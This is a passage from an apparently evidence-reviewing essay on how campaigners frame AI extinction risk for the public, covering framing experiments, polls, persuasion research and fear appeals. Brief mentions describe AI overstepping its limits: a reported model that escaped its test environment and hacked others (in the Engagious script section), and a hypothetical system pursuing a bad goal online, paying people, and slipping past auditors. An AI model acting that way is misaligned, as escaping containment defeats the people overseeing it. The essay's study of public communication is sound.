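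A weaker claim in the theory, that reminders of death bring death to mind, has held up. In *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025), people at 22 labs wrote about either their own death or dental pain, then completed words such as COFF_ _. Those who had written about death produced more death-related words, such as "coffin" rather than "coffee", especially if they did the task right away. The argument against extinction warnings also depends on people then becoming defensive, and that effect keeps failing to replicate. People may still dislike talking about death for ordinary reasons, and an extinction message could do badly for reasons unrelated to death.

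Construal-level theory, the theory behind psychological distance, has a similar record. It holds that people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, unlikely, or socially remote. Superintelligence can seem distant in all of these ways. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla, Ask and many collaborators, 2026) tested the theory on 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. Distance in time had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary), compared with 0.92 in the original study. Distance in space had an effect of 0.04, compared with 0.55, and likelihood had an effect of 0.03. Social distance had an effect opposite to the theory's prediction, but it disappeared once the researchers corrected for a flaw in the answer options. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*,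 a 2025 SIPS conference presentation, reported that 19 of 20 published studies of the theory failed to replicate.

These results concern whether distance makes people think abstractly. Campaigners care more about whether it stops people from acting, and research on climate change is discouraging on that question too. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviewed the literature and found that most people already see climate change as happening now and nearby, and that making it feel closer didn't reliably lead to more action.

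A personal story can still make an unfamiliar risk feel close, and sometimes change opinions. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program the researchers built that asks people about their lives, writes the opening of a scenario set in those lives, and suggests phrases as they continue the story. Participants in one experiment wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants, and those in another wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. The researchers randomly assigned other people to read an expert's story on the same broad topic, or to use the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

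Compared with unrelated writing, the personal stories made the risk feel closer by 0.80 standard deviations for science funding and 0.90 for satellites. Support for policies to protect satellites rose by 0.67, but support for science funding rose by only 0.10, which could be due to chance. Support for science funding rose by 0.21 among people who knew little about it and hardly changed among the rest.

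Few people have settled views on superintelligence, so it probably resembles satellite security more than science funding. But participants could easily imagine a day without navigation or working phones, whereas a story about extinction is harder to set in someone's own life because it leaves little daily life to describe. A story about losing control of AI at work or at the bank might suit this method better.

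Availability is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether the letter K appears more often as the first or third letter of a word. Most chose the first, although K is more common as the third, because it's easier to think of words by their first letter. Nobody can recall an example of human extinction, so this habit would probably lead people to judge it extremely unlikely.

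*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, was 5% in two American samples and 15% in a Chinese sample. In each sample, about three quarters of people put the chance at 1% or more. These were small online surveys from 2022 to 2024, and some people may write 5% because it feels like a small number. Still, the American figure is close to the median of 6% that 80 experts on extinction risk gave in a separate survey. Availability, the tendency to judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind, seems to explain these estimates less well than it explains why people think of misuse first, since almost everyone can recall a scam.

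Psychologists have much firmer evidence for exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps multiplying. Suppose something doubles every year, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. Someone who expects it to keep growing by 4 a year, as it did last year, will predict that it reaches 36 after seven more years, but it will reach 1,024. During the Covid pandemic, the psychologist Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans made this mistake about infections, and that correcting it increased support for social distancing.

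Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the same bias makes fast AI scenarios seem unrealistic. This is plausible, but no comparable experiment about AI supports it. Correcting the bias would also be harder for AI than for a virus, because epidemiologists agree on how an uncontrolled virus spreads, while AI researchers disagree about how quickly AI could improve itself. Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so they don't seem complacent about its speed.

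Trippenbach and colleagues note that *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* help audiences imagine losing control of AI, but also make it look like fantasy. Only 2.9% of those who rejected the 2023 statement, about ten people, mentioned science fiction among their reasons. Films could have a larger effect by teaching people what to expect from a dangerous machine. Another 5% said that AI lacked the intelligence, feelings or autonomy to do harm, and two people said that it had no body. Film villains usually have both motives and a body, but a real system could do harm without either, by pursuing a badly chosen goal over the internet and paying people to do the physical work.

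### How bad people think extinction would be

People may also understand the word "extinction" differently from the researchers who use it. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was greater than the difference between the first and second, because survivors could rebuild but extinction would end humanity's future.

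Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of this to the public in which the lesser catastrophe killed 80% of people. In a population of eight billion, that catastrophe would kill 6.4 billion, and extinction would kill 1.6 billion more. Counting deaths alone, the step from no catastrophe to the lesser one is four times as large as the step from there to extinction. People who still find the second step worse consider extinction "uniquely bad". The table shows how common that view was among participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst.

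| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
| 80% or 100% of people become unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and humanity would otherwise have a very long, happy future | 77% | 67% |

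The American result for the question about children could be chance, but the rest of the pattern held in both countries. When people picture extinction, they mostly think of the victims. A short reminder about the future roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

This may be one reason why the comparison with nuclear war went so badly in 2023. If people see extinction as a very large disaster rather than a unique one, it makes sense for them to give priority to a disaster that seems more likely. They aren't necessarily wrong, since philosophers disagree about whether it is a harm at all if future people are never born. A campaign doesn't need to settle that question, because someone who cares only about people alive today still has good reason to object to a machine that might kill them.

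### What a talk or a few pages can change

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the book's argument. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event on how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Among the 89 of about 180 attendees who completed both surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

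| Heard or read about the risk before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern fits Zaller's model, in which people who know less about a subject accept more of what they hear about it. The newcomers hadn't started with lower estimates, so having more room to rise doesn't explain the pattern. Their confidence in their answers also rose the most.

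But 60% of 15 people is nine people, and this audience was very different from the low-interest public. Everyone in it had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their typical estimate before Soares spoke was around 50%, ten times the median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Agreement with the extinction statement was already 93%, and it rose to 96%.

Another problem is that 40 people answered only the first survey, and unconvinced listeners may have been less likely to fill in the second. If none of those 40 raised their estimate, the share who did falls from 33% to 22%. Kestin and Soares also waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known beforehand, and by then someone impressed by the talk might have felt they had known very little.

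A before-and-after survey without a control group can't separate the effect of a message from everything else that might change the answers:

observed change = effect of the message + change that would have happened anyway + change caused by the survey itself

Little besides the talk is likely to change someone's mind about AI during an hour in a lecture hall. The pressure to please the speaker matters more here, because people who have just listened to Soares know which answer he would like. Anonymous polling, which Kestin and Soares used, reduces that pressure but can't remove it. A control group who heard a talk about black holes would show how much answers change when people see the same questions twice. But that group wouldn't feel any pressure to say that AI is dangerous, so researchers would also need to compare competing messages about AI, or ask again weeks later in a survey with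 no obvious link to the talk.

Self-selection is a separate problem, and random assignment within the audience wouldn't solve it. Even a perfectly measured effect on people who go to book talks about extinction could be a poor guide to the effect on people who would never go.

Noah Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, reported a more dramatic result from a pilot with 100 Americans. Each read one of four short texts: expert opinion, AI systems that take their goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence involving an eight-year-old, or a gradual loss of control. Reading the text and answering the questions took about three minutes on average, and 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risk. Most of these increases were mild or moderate, with 21% "much more concerned".

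The pilot had no control group and didn't measure concern beforehand. Wilson asked readers whether the text had changed their concern, which invites them to say yes. They could pick one answer for less concern, one for no change, and three for more. Twenty of the hundred readers were his friends and family. The 79% shows that people will readily report being moved by a short text, but it doesn't measure how many were actually moved.

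Comparing the four texts with each other makes better use of the data, because every reader faced the same lopsided question. The loss-of-control story left the largest share of its readers at least moderately more concerned, 68% (17 of 25), and the text about literal goals left the smallest, 40% (10 of 25). With so few readers, differences this large among the four texts could easily be chance, but the story would be a sensible candidate for a larger experiment.

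In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as "how they think", changes people's views of it. Critics worry that such language misleads the public, while a campaigner might hope that it makes the danger easier to picture. The researchers randomly assigned people to read seven or eight pages about either chatbots or recommendation systems, with or without human terms. They asked participants questions before and after the reading and compared how much each group's answers changed. The human terms made little or no difference to almost any of the answers.

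A fifth group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risks. The researchers compared these people only with their own earlier answers, mainly to check that one reading session could change views at all. After reading, they took a gloomier view of AI's effect on society and were less confident that testing can make AI safe. The Bayes factors, which express how many times better the data fit a change than no change, were about 147,000 for the first shift and 37 for the second.

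On whether humans might lose control of AI, the result was inconclusive. That is the view closest to the case about superintelligence, and several pages of warnings didn't clearly change it. The researchers asked different questions on this subject before and after, which makes a real shift harder to detect. Still, readers seem to have come away with a darker general impression of AI more reliably than with the specific idea. (The paper also calls the evidence that these readers began describing chatbots in more human terms strong, though the Bayes factor was only 2.7.)

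Even an explanation that works may not change people's priorities. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Another sample ranked extinction risk against seven other issues and placed it sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

In early 2023, the researchers ran two randomized experiments to see whether explanation could change people's priorities. In one, they asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, a comparison that makes extinction look larger. The median probability at which participants would make preventing extinction the top priority fell from 20% to 9.5%, but their choices between preventing extinction and addressing issues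 such as health care barely changed.

In the other experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Most passed the practice questions. The trained group's median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group, but both groups gave extinction the same priority. Neither experiment explained superintelligence, and a vivid account of one danger might do more than a lesson about extinction in general. But even after learning why an unlikely disaster can deserve attention, the trained participants on average still preferred to spend the money on things like hospitals and schools.

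## Extinction, jobs or children: how the choice of frame works

Even people who learn more about extinction risk tend to rank it below hospitals and schools, so a campaign might do better to start with something they already rank highly. A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first. For AI, that could be extinction or near harms, which people already see or expect soon, such as job loss or damage to children. Some of the campaigners who worry most about extinction now think they should start with near harms.

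### Rewording a fact or choosing a different one

The word "framing" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. One program would certainly save 200. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option. When a second group saw the same programs described in terms of deaths, only 22% chose the certain option, under which 400 people would die. The outcomes were the same, so the wording alone seems to account for the 50-percentage-point difference.

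A campaign could describe the same AI risk as a 5% chance of extinction or a 95% chance of avoiding it. Campaigners, however, are arguing over which of several different claims to emphasize, such as "AI may take your job" or "AI may kill everyone", and a person can believe one and reject the other. Political scientists call this choice emphasis framing. Someone who responds to the first claim but not the second hasn't made a mistake in logic, whereas people arguably do in the disease problem.

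The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman describe emphasis framing with a simple sum:

opinion = Σ wᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is how good or bad a person thinks AI is in one respect, and wᵢ is the weight they give that respect. Suppose someone rates AI +3 for convenience, −2 for jobs and −5 for extinction, with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Their overall opinion is 1.5 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.2, which is slightly favorable. After a conversation about extinction, the weights might become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which lowers their opinion to −0.9. Their opinion falls even though they have learned nothing new about AI, because they are thinking more about a danger they already believed in.

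If people consider extinction impossible, giving it more weight achieves very little. They would first have to be convinced that it could happen. A message about jobs rarely has this problem. A survey by the AI company Anthropic found that 64% of Americans worry that AI will displace jobs, and this was the top fear among both Democrats and Republicans. For all but three of the harms in the survey, most people said they weren't worried.

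### A contest between eighteen messages

Trippenbach and colleagues made the most direct comparison of these frames in a survey of 1,063 Americans on October 20–21, 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to learn which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

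The jobs frame did best, the children frame also did well, and the existential risk frame came last. The frame about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

This method is best-worst scaling, also known as MaxDiff. Its main advantage is that it forces people to choose, whereas on a rating scale they can call every message compelling. The number of times each message appeared is easy to work out:

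1,063 people × 15 questions × 4 messages ÷ 18 = about 3,543 showings per message

If people picked at random, each message would be "best" in 25% of its 3,543 showings, or about 886 times, and "worst" equally often. A message's score is its "best" picks minus its "worst" picks, divided by its showings. For example, a message picked as best 1,240 times and worst 531 times would score (1,240 − 531) ÷ 3,543, or +0.20. With that many showings, chance would rarely move a message's "best" rate by more than a point or two.

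The ranking of these 18 messages is probably reliable for the people who took the survey. The ranking of the themes is less reliable, because each theme had only three messages. One of the mental health messages, about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the user doubt what was real, scored so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme, which would otherwise have been zero. A single weak message may also have lowered the score for existential risk, or a better one might have raised it.

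The paper's abstract also overstates the result. It calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme across all demographics, but the theme ranked worst or second-worst for most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality. Enthusiasm for the jobs and children themes was greatest among people aged 65 and over, many of whom are retired and have adult children.

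Children seem the safer of the two leading themes. All three messages about children did about equally well, and even people without children ranked the theme second. Jobs came first, but people in focus groups rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political issue and often thought it was up to them to retrain. That is a problem for a theme meant to get people to call their representative.

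### Why the winner might not persuade anyone

Trippenbach and colleagues didn't measure a treatment effect, which is the difference in outcome between people randomly assigned to see a message and people assigned not to see it. Everybody in their survey saw many messages, and nobody reported an opinion both before and after seeing them.

The scores also can't show whether a message works at all. Every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so the picks cancel out across all the messages. Some theme has to come first and another last, whether all six are persuasive or none are. The invented numbers below show three situations that could each produce the ranking Trippenbach and colleagues found. Each figure is the rise in support for strict AI rules, in percentage points, among people who see the message.

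| Theme | Everything works | Nothing works | The ranking misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs (ranked high) | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Children (ranked high) | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Existential risk (ranked last) | 6 | 0 | 5 |

The last column is plausible. People asked to pick a compelling message may well pick one they already agree with. Most Americans already worry about jobs, so a message about jobs could win easily even if it contains nothing new to them. A message about extinction could seem odd to most people but change the minds of the few who had never considered it.

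Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala of the Seismic Foundation, which does communications work on AI risk, ran the test with Jai Bhambra of the agency Blue State and Rowan Emslie of the think tank Centre for Future Generations. People who craft messages for a living have some interest in finding that the choice of message matters, but they have no obvious interest in extinction coming last. They count themselves among the people whom warnings of extinction moved to act, and they call their result counterintuitive for that community.

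### What happens when researchers assign the message

In randomized experiments, messages about AI have changed people's views, at least for a while. In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University gave about 3,000 Americans a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, others read a parallel article on its risks, and the rest read nothing more. On seven-point scales, the risk article made people's views of AI's effects on things like jobs and health care 0.80 points more negative, while the benefits article made them 0.40 points more positive. Support for federal regulation rose by only 0.21 points among people who read about the risks and didn't fall among those who read about the benefits.

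These effects might be slightly overstated. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skip, so the groups that read one were left with more patient people. The article about risks also covered jobs, health care, safety and education together, so nobody can tell which topic caused its effect.

Shorter messages seem to do much less. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested a single sentence saying that AI brings dangers, will disrupt lives and could end humanity. Of the people who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who didn't. The study was done before ChatGPT, when people had less reason to take the idea seriously. But its result may still apply to placard slogans, which are closer in length to one sentence than to 400 words.

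Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested the jobs frame in a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned some to read a statement by a fictitious politician who predicted that automation and AI would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one, or none. Those who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, so nearly all of them understood it.

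Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The three-paragraph statement about job losses raised that share by 6.7 points, but it had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition about AI. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered that willingness by 3 to 3.5 points. About two months later, a smaller follow-up survey found no remaining difference between the groups in demand for intervention.

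Battiston and colleagues also gave people a real petition to sign on Change.org. About 43% had said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% of the sample did. The link came at the end of the survey, against the researchers' wishes, and some people had probably lost interest by then. The gap still matters, because the contest between the 18 messages relied entirely on people's own sense of what would make them act.

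A jobs message can lead people to say that the government should act, but whether they will act themselves is much less certain. No comparable experiment has tested jobs, children and extinction messages against each other.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Another objection to extinction messages, known as the distraction hypothesis, is that dramatic talk about the future draws attention away from harms that AI causes today, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. If that's right, campaigners who warn about superintelligence are doing damage even if they are correct about the danger.

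*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, 1,500 from the United Kingdom and the rest from the United States. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the stories would differ in content but not in tone. A control group saw no stories, and everyone else saw five about existential risk, five about immediate harms or five about benefits.

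The stories about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction hypothesis is right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

| What people rated about immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
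|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How serious they would be (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After a correction for the number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested, only the +0.18 clearly holds up, and it is in the opposite direction from what distraction would produce. The −0.42 is the only sign of distraction, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment, which was larger, didn't reproduce it. Its published figures imply that an average fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential risks, even when they had just read about catastrophe.

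That result is good evidence against distraction in individual readers. It fits the Pulse survey, where people who worried about bias and privacy also tended to worry about severe danger. The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the result to argue more generally that one worry about AI usually adds to another.

But people can rate every danger higher at once, while a newspaper has only one front page and a legislature can pass only so many bills in a session. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that one danger distracts individuals from others, but leaves open what happens to research funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

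*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found that wider version largely unsupported, since attention to present harms has held steady or grown while talk of extinction has spread. I'd put less weight on this than on the experiments, because attention to AI of every kind has grown since ChatGPT, and attention to present harms could have risen and still be lower than it would have been without the talk of extinction. But the critics who claim that distraction is happening haven't shown it either, and a campaigner has little reason to avoid the subject of extinction on these grounds alone.

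### The alternative can matter more than the wording

A frame also sets what people compare a proposal with. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proves them safe. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, compared with 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

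A question about data centers had a similar result. Fifty-seven percent chose to ban local data centers when the other option was to allow them with no rules for their AI systems. When the other option included safety rules, 38% chose the identically worded ban.

Support for oversight looked steadier, ranging from 59% to 78% across eight questions. The questions covered different policies. National-security testing got 59%, and mandatory standards got 78% when the alternative was no regulation. Some of that gap must come from the policies themselves, though the institute presents the results as proof that wording makes little difference.

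Support for limiting AI can also depend on whether the question offers an alternative. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. That question offered no alternative, which made it easy to agree. When people could choose standards instead, 21% supported a similar, though not identical, proposal to ban anything more powerful than today's systems. A campaign to halt superintelligence might start with four in five voters and lose most of them once someone offers a milder law.

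### Does worry about jobs reach superintelligence?

If a campaign about jobs or children succeeds, voters may demand and get policies that address only those concerns. A worker who fears replacement might want retraining, a higher minimum wage or a tax on robots, and a parent might want age checks on chatbots. A government could do all of this without slowing down a company that is trying to build superintelligence.

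Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the step from near harms to catastrophic ones is "not automatic". They put their hope in policies that address both. After a teenager's suicide, for example, legislators might require companies to test systems before release, pay for independent audits, accept liability and protect whistleblowers. The same laws could later help to catch a far more dangerous system. They compare this with environmental politics, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting agenda. They concede that the public might settle for parental controls and lose interest.

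I find the example of testing plausible but not very reassuring. An audit that checks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm gives a government some staff and legal powers, but the auditors wouldn't know how to tell whether a superintelligence was about to escape control. Somebody would have to write tests for that into the law, and the parents who had pushed for the law would have no particular reason to insist on them.

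The evidence on jobs is mixed. Battiston and colleagues let people choose from nine policies, including a universal income, lower taxes on labor and stronger regulation of AI. The gloomy statement about jobs raised support for regulation slightly, but so did the cheerful one, which suggests that people responded more to the subject than to the frame. They also describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025), who showed workers a video of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The video raised support for a tax on automation and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. So a threat to someone's own job can lead them to support policies aimed at AI itself. But this is very different from wanting limits on superintelligence, and those workers may simply have wanted to keep AI out of their own workplaces.

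A script can also make the connection for the audience. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who reacted to messages about AI as they heard them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story in a fixed order:

- current problems, such as jobs, data centers, harm to children and loss of privacy
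- emerging problems, with the example of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others
- future problems, from people who use AI to cause a catastrophe to AI that threatens humanity by itself
- specific laws, such as government testing, incident reports and a "kill switch"

Engagious reports that this worked with all four groups. In the first round, the script relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, and conservatives found the catastrophic part unconvincing. For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of the escaped model, and people no longer saw the future problems as fearmongering.

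The order itself remains untested. Engagious assumed from the start that the script had to begin with current problems, and it doesn't describe a version that began with extinction. It published no figures, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber because users didn't think this was happening to them. The mention of the escaped model may account for most of the script's effect, and it might have worked just as well in the opening sentence.

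Participants also supported the proposed laws whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This helps campaigners who only want those laws, but it also means that support for a kill switch is very weak evidence that an audience took in the warning.

### What climate campaigners found

Climate campaigners have been trying to reach people through other subjects for much longer. In 2012 Teresa Myers and colleagues gave Americans news articles that presented climate change as a problem for the environment, public health or national security. The health article was the most likely to make people feel hopeful. The security article seemed to anger some people, mainly those who already doubted that climate change was a problem.

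Later experiments that measured political views were less encouraging. In 2016 Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath tried justifying climate policy by its benefits for health, the economy or the community, and found that this did no better than the usual argument about climate risks. In 2017 Shane Singh and Meili Swanson tested frames about national security, human rights and the environment. None had an overall effect on how important people thought climate policy was, and some may have made Republicans consider it less important. Singh and Swanson's results are the most relevant here, because AI campaigns struggle to get people to see the issue as important.

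Even interventions that do more than change what a message is about have small effects. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Having people write a letter to a member of a future generation increased policy support the most, by 2.6%.

Framing might influence opinions about AI more easily than opinions about climate change. By 2016, most Americans had heard about climate change for years and knew where their party stood, while opinions about AI are still unsettled enough for a single article to change them.

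AI is also harder than climate change because fixing its near harms may not reduce the larger danger. Closing a coal plant cleans the air and cuts carbon emissions, so someone who only cares about asthma still supports the right climate policy, but retraining an accountant who lost work to AI does nothing about superintelligence. Concern about near harms helps only when the same remedy addresses both problems, as a law making companies liable for whatever their systems do might. A campaign should probably choose the law first and then look for a near harm that gives people a reason to support it.

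### An experiment that would settle more of this

A better test would randomly assign people with little interest in technology to one of five groups. One would read about something unrelated, one about jobs or children, and one about extinction. The other two would read about both of the last two topics, in opposite orders, which would test Engagious's assumption.

Researchers would then ask about limits on superintelligence separately from worker protection and child safety. Suppose the jobs message raised support for worker protection by 8 points and support for limits on superintelligence by 2. Then a quarter of the effect would have carried over:

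carry-over = effect on limits for superintelligence ÷ effect on worker protection = 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25

If the extinction message raised support for those limits by 5 points, it would be the better choice for building that support, even if nobody found it compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues would be right if it raised support by only 1 point, and that result would be better evidence for their view than their ranking is.

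The researchers should also ask people, in an open question, what the country's most important problem is, and invite them to write to their representative. What people wrote would be more informative than how many wrote, because it would show whether those who had read about jobs also mentioned losing control of AI. A second survey a few weeks later would show how much of any effect remained.

This would be expensive, but not unreasonably so. To reliably detect a 3-point difference when about half of people support a policy, each group would need roughly 4,400 people, or 22,000 in all, about twice as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited. A cheaper start would be to reuse their public data. One of their groups read only about immediate harms, so anyone could check whether those stories also raised concern about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi discuss results only for the reverse, the effect of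 extinction stories on concern about immediate harms.

### The case for saying it plainly

Nate Soares thinks much of this strategizing is a mistake. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that people who believe AI could kill everyone should say so, loudly and often. Listeners pick up on social cues, he writes, so a speaker who seems ashamed of a belief teaches them to treat it as shameful. Soares doesn't object to politeness, as long as the speaker states the belief plainly. He would accept "My best understanding is that this could kill us, and you don't have to agree," but he would object if someone who fears superintelligence said only that terrorists shouldn't get help with bioweapons.

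Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. A friend who had helped write it concluded that it was slightly too controversial, but Soares concluded that it was too timid. Politicians had understood it as ordinary regulation of a growing industry. He thinks anyone who heard it was about extinction had reason to be suspicious, because people who expect everyone to die would usually ask for more than annual reports.

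Soares admits that the story fits both views. His other evidence is the praise he and Eliezer Yudkowsky collected for their book. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly. But most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and the famous strangers they emailed mostly didn't reply. Praise from experts who agreed to read a book is also weak evidence of how somebody who avoids the news would react. The Harvard audience is slightly better evidence. In the survey by Kestin and Soares, the share who strongly agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, so a blunt talk at least didn't put off the people who had come to hear one.

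The best evidence against relying on plain statements of the risk is that many people already accept the claim and it doesn't seem to matter to them. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but 25% thought so and did not name AI as one of their top two issues. That means about one in fourteen of the voters who expected extinction named AI as a top issue, compared with about one in seventeen (6%) of all voters, so believing in the danger apparently did almost nothing to make AI a higher priority.

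That result favors the other side less than it might seem to. Far more people worry about AI and jobs than expect extinction, but this hasn't made AI a higher priority for them either.

Another objection is that the strategy is dishonest. Someone who worries most about superintelligence but campaigns about teenagers and chatbots is using a concern they consider secondary to get support for something else. Voters might reasonably resent that if they found out, which they easily could, because Trippenbach and colleagues published the strategy under their own names.

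The usual reply is that near harms are real. Teenagers have died, and a campaigner can care about both those deaths and extinction. Nobody has to mention their greatest fear first in every conversation, and Soares is happy to work with politicians where their interests overlap. I think this reply succeeds if the campaigner would support the proposed law for the reason they give in public, and would answer truthfully if asked what else worries them. It fails if they present a law as child protection when they know it would do little for children. The Engagious script does fairly well by this standard, since it starts with jobs and then covers the threat to humanity.

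Honesty also limits how bluntly a speaker can describe the risk. Soares offers "this is your most likely cause of death" as an example of courage, and for him it may be. But someone who shares the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% can't honestly say that. One commenter on his post, who didn't believe that everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence, suggested finding the position you do hold with confidence and stating it without embarrassment. Another warned against treating a claim as obvious when it isn't obvious to the listener, who may then feel unable to ask why. This second piece of advice seems more useful for an audience that has never thought about superintelligence. "I think there's a real chance this kills us, and I know that sounds strange" is still a plain statement, and it leaves the listener room to ask how.

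## Fear, hope and having something to do

Someone who accepts that superintelligence could kill them will probably want to know what they can do about it. Their answer depends on efficacy, the belief that a response would work and that they can carry it out. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether frightening people helps a campaign, and much of the argument is now about efficacy.

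### From fear to action or denial

In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high school students one of three talks on tooth decay. The most frightening talk changed the students' habits the least. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defensive reactions that Janis and Feshbach identified: people stopped paying attention, turned against the speaker, or forgot and played down what they had heard. But in many later experiments, the more frightening message worked better.

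In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, Witte (1992) tried to explain both results with the extended parallel process model. In this model, a person who hears a warning first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems small, they stop there and do nothing.

If a danger seems large, people become afraid and judge whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). Those who are confident of both try to reduce the danger, while the rest try to reduce their fear, usually by denying the danger or avoiding the subject. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of drivers who decide they can text safely.

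Witte and colleagues later turned this comparison into a questionnaire score:

score = efficacy − threat

Suppose efficacy and threat are each the sum of six answers on a scale from 1 to 5. A smoker with 21 for efficacy and 27 for threat scores −6, so the model predicts denial. If a doctor explains nicotine patches and the smoker's efficacy rises to 28, the score becomes +1. The model then predicts an attempt to quit, although the smoker finds cancer just as threatening as before.

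The table shows how each combination might play out.

| Threat and efficacy | After a smoking warning | After a superintelligence warning |
|---|---|---|
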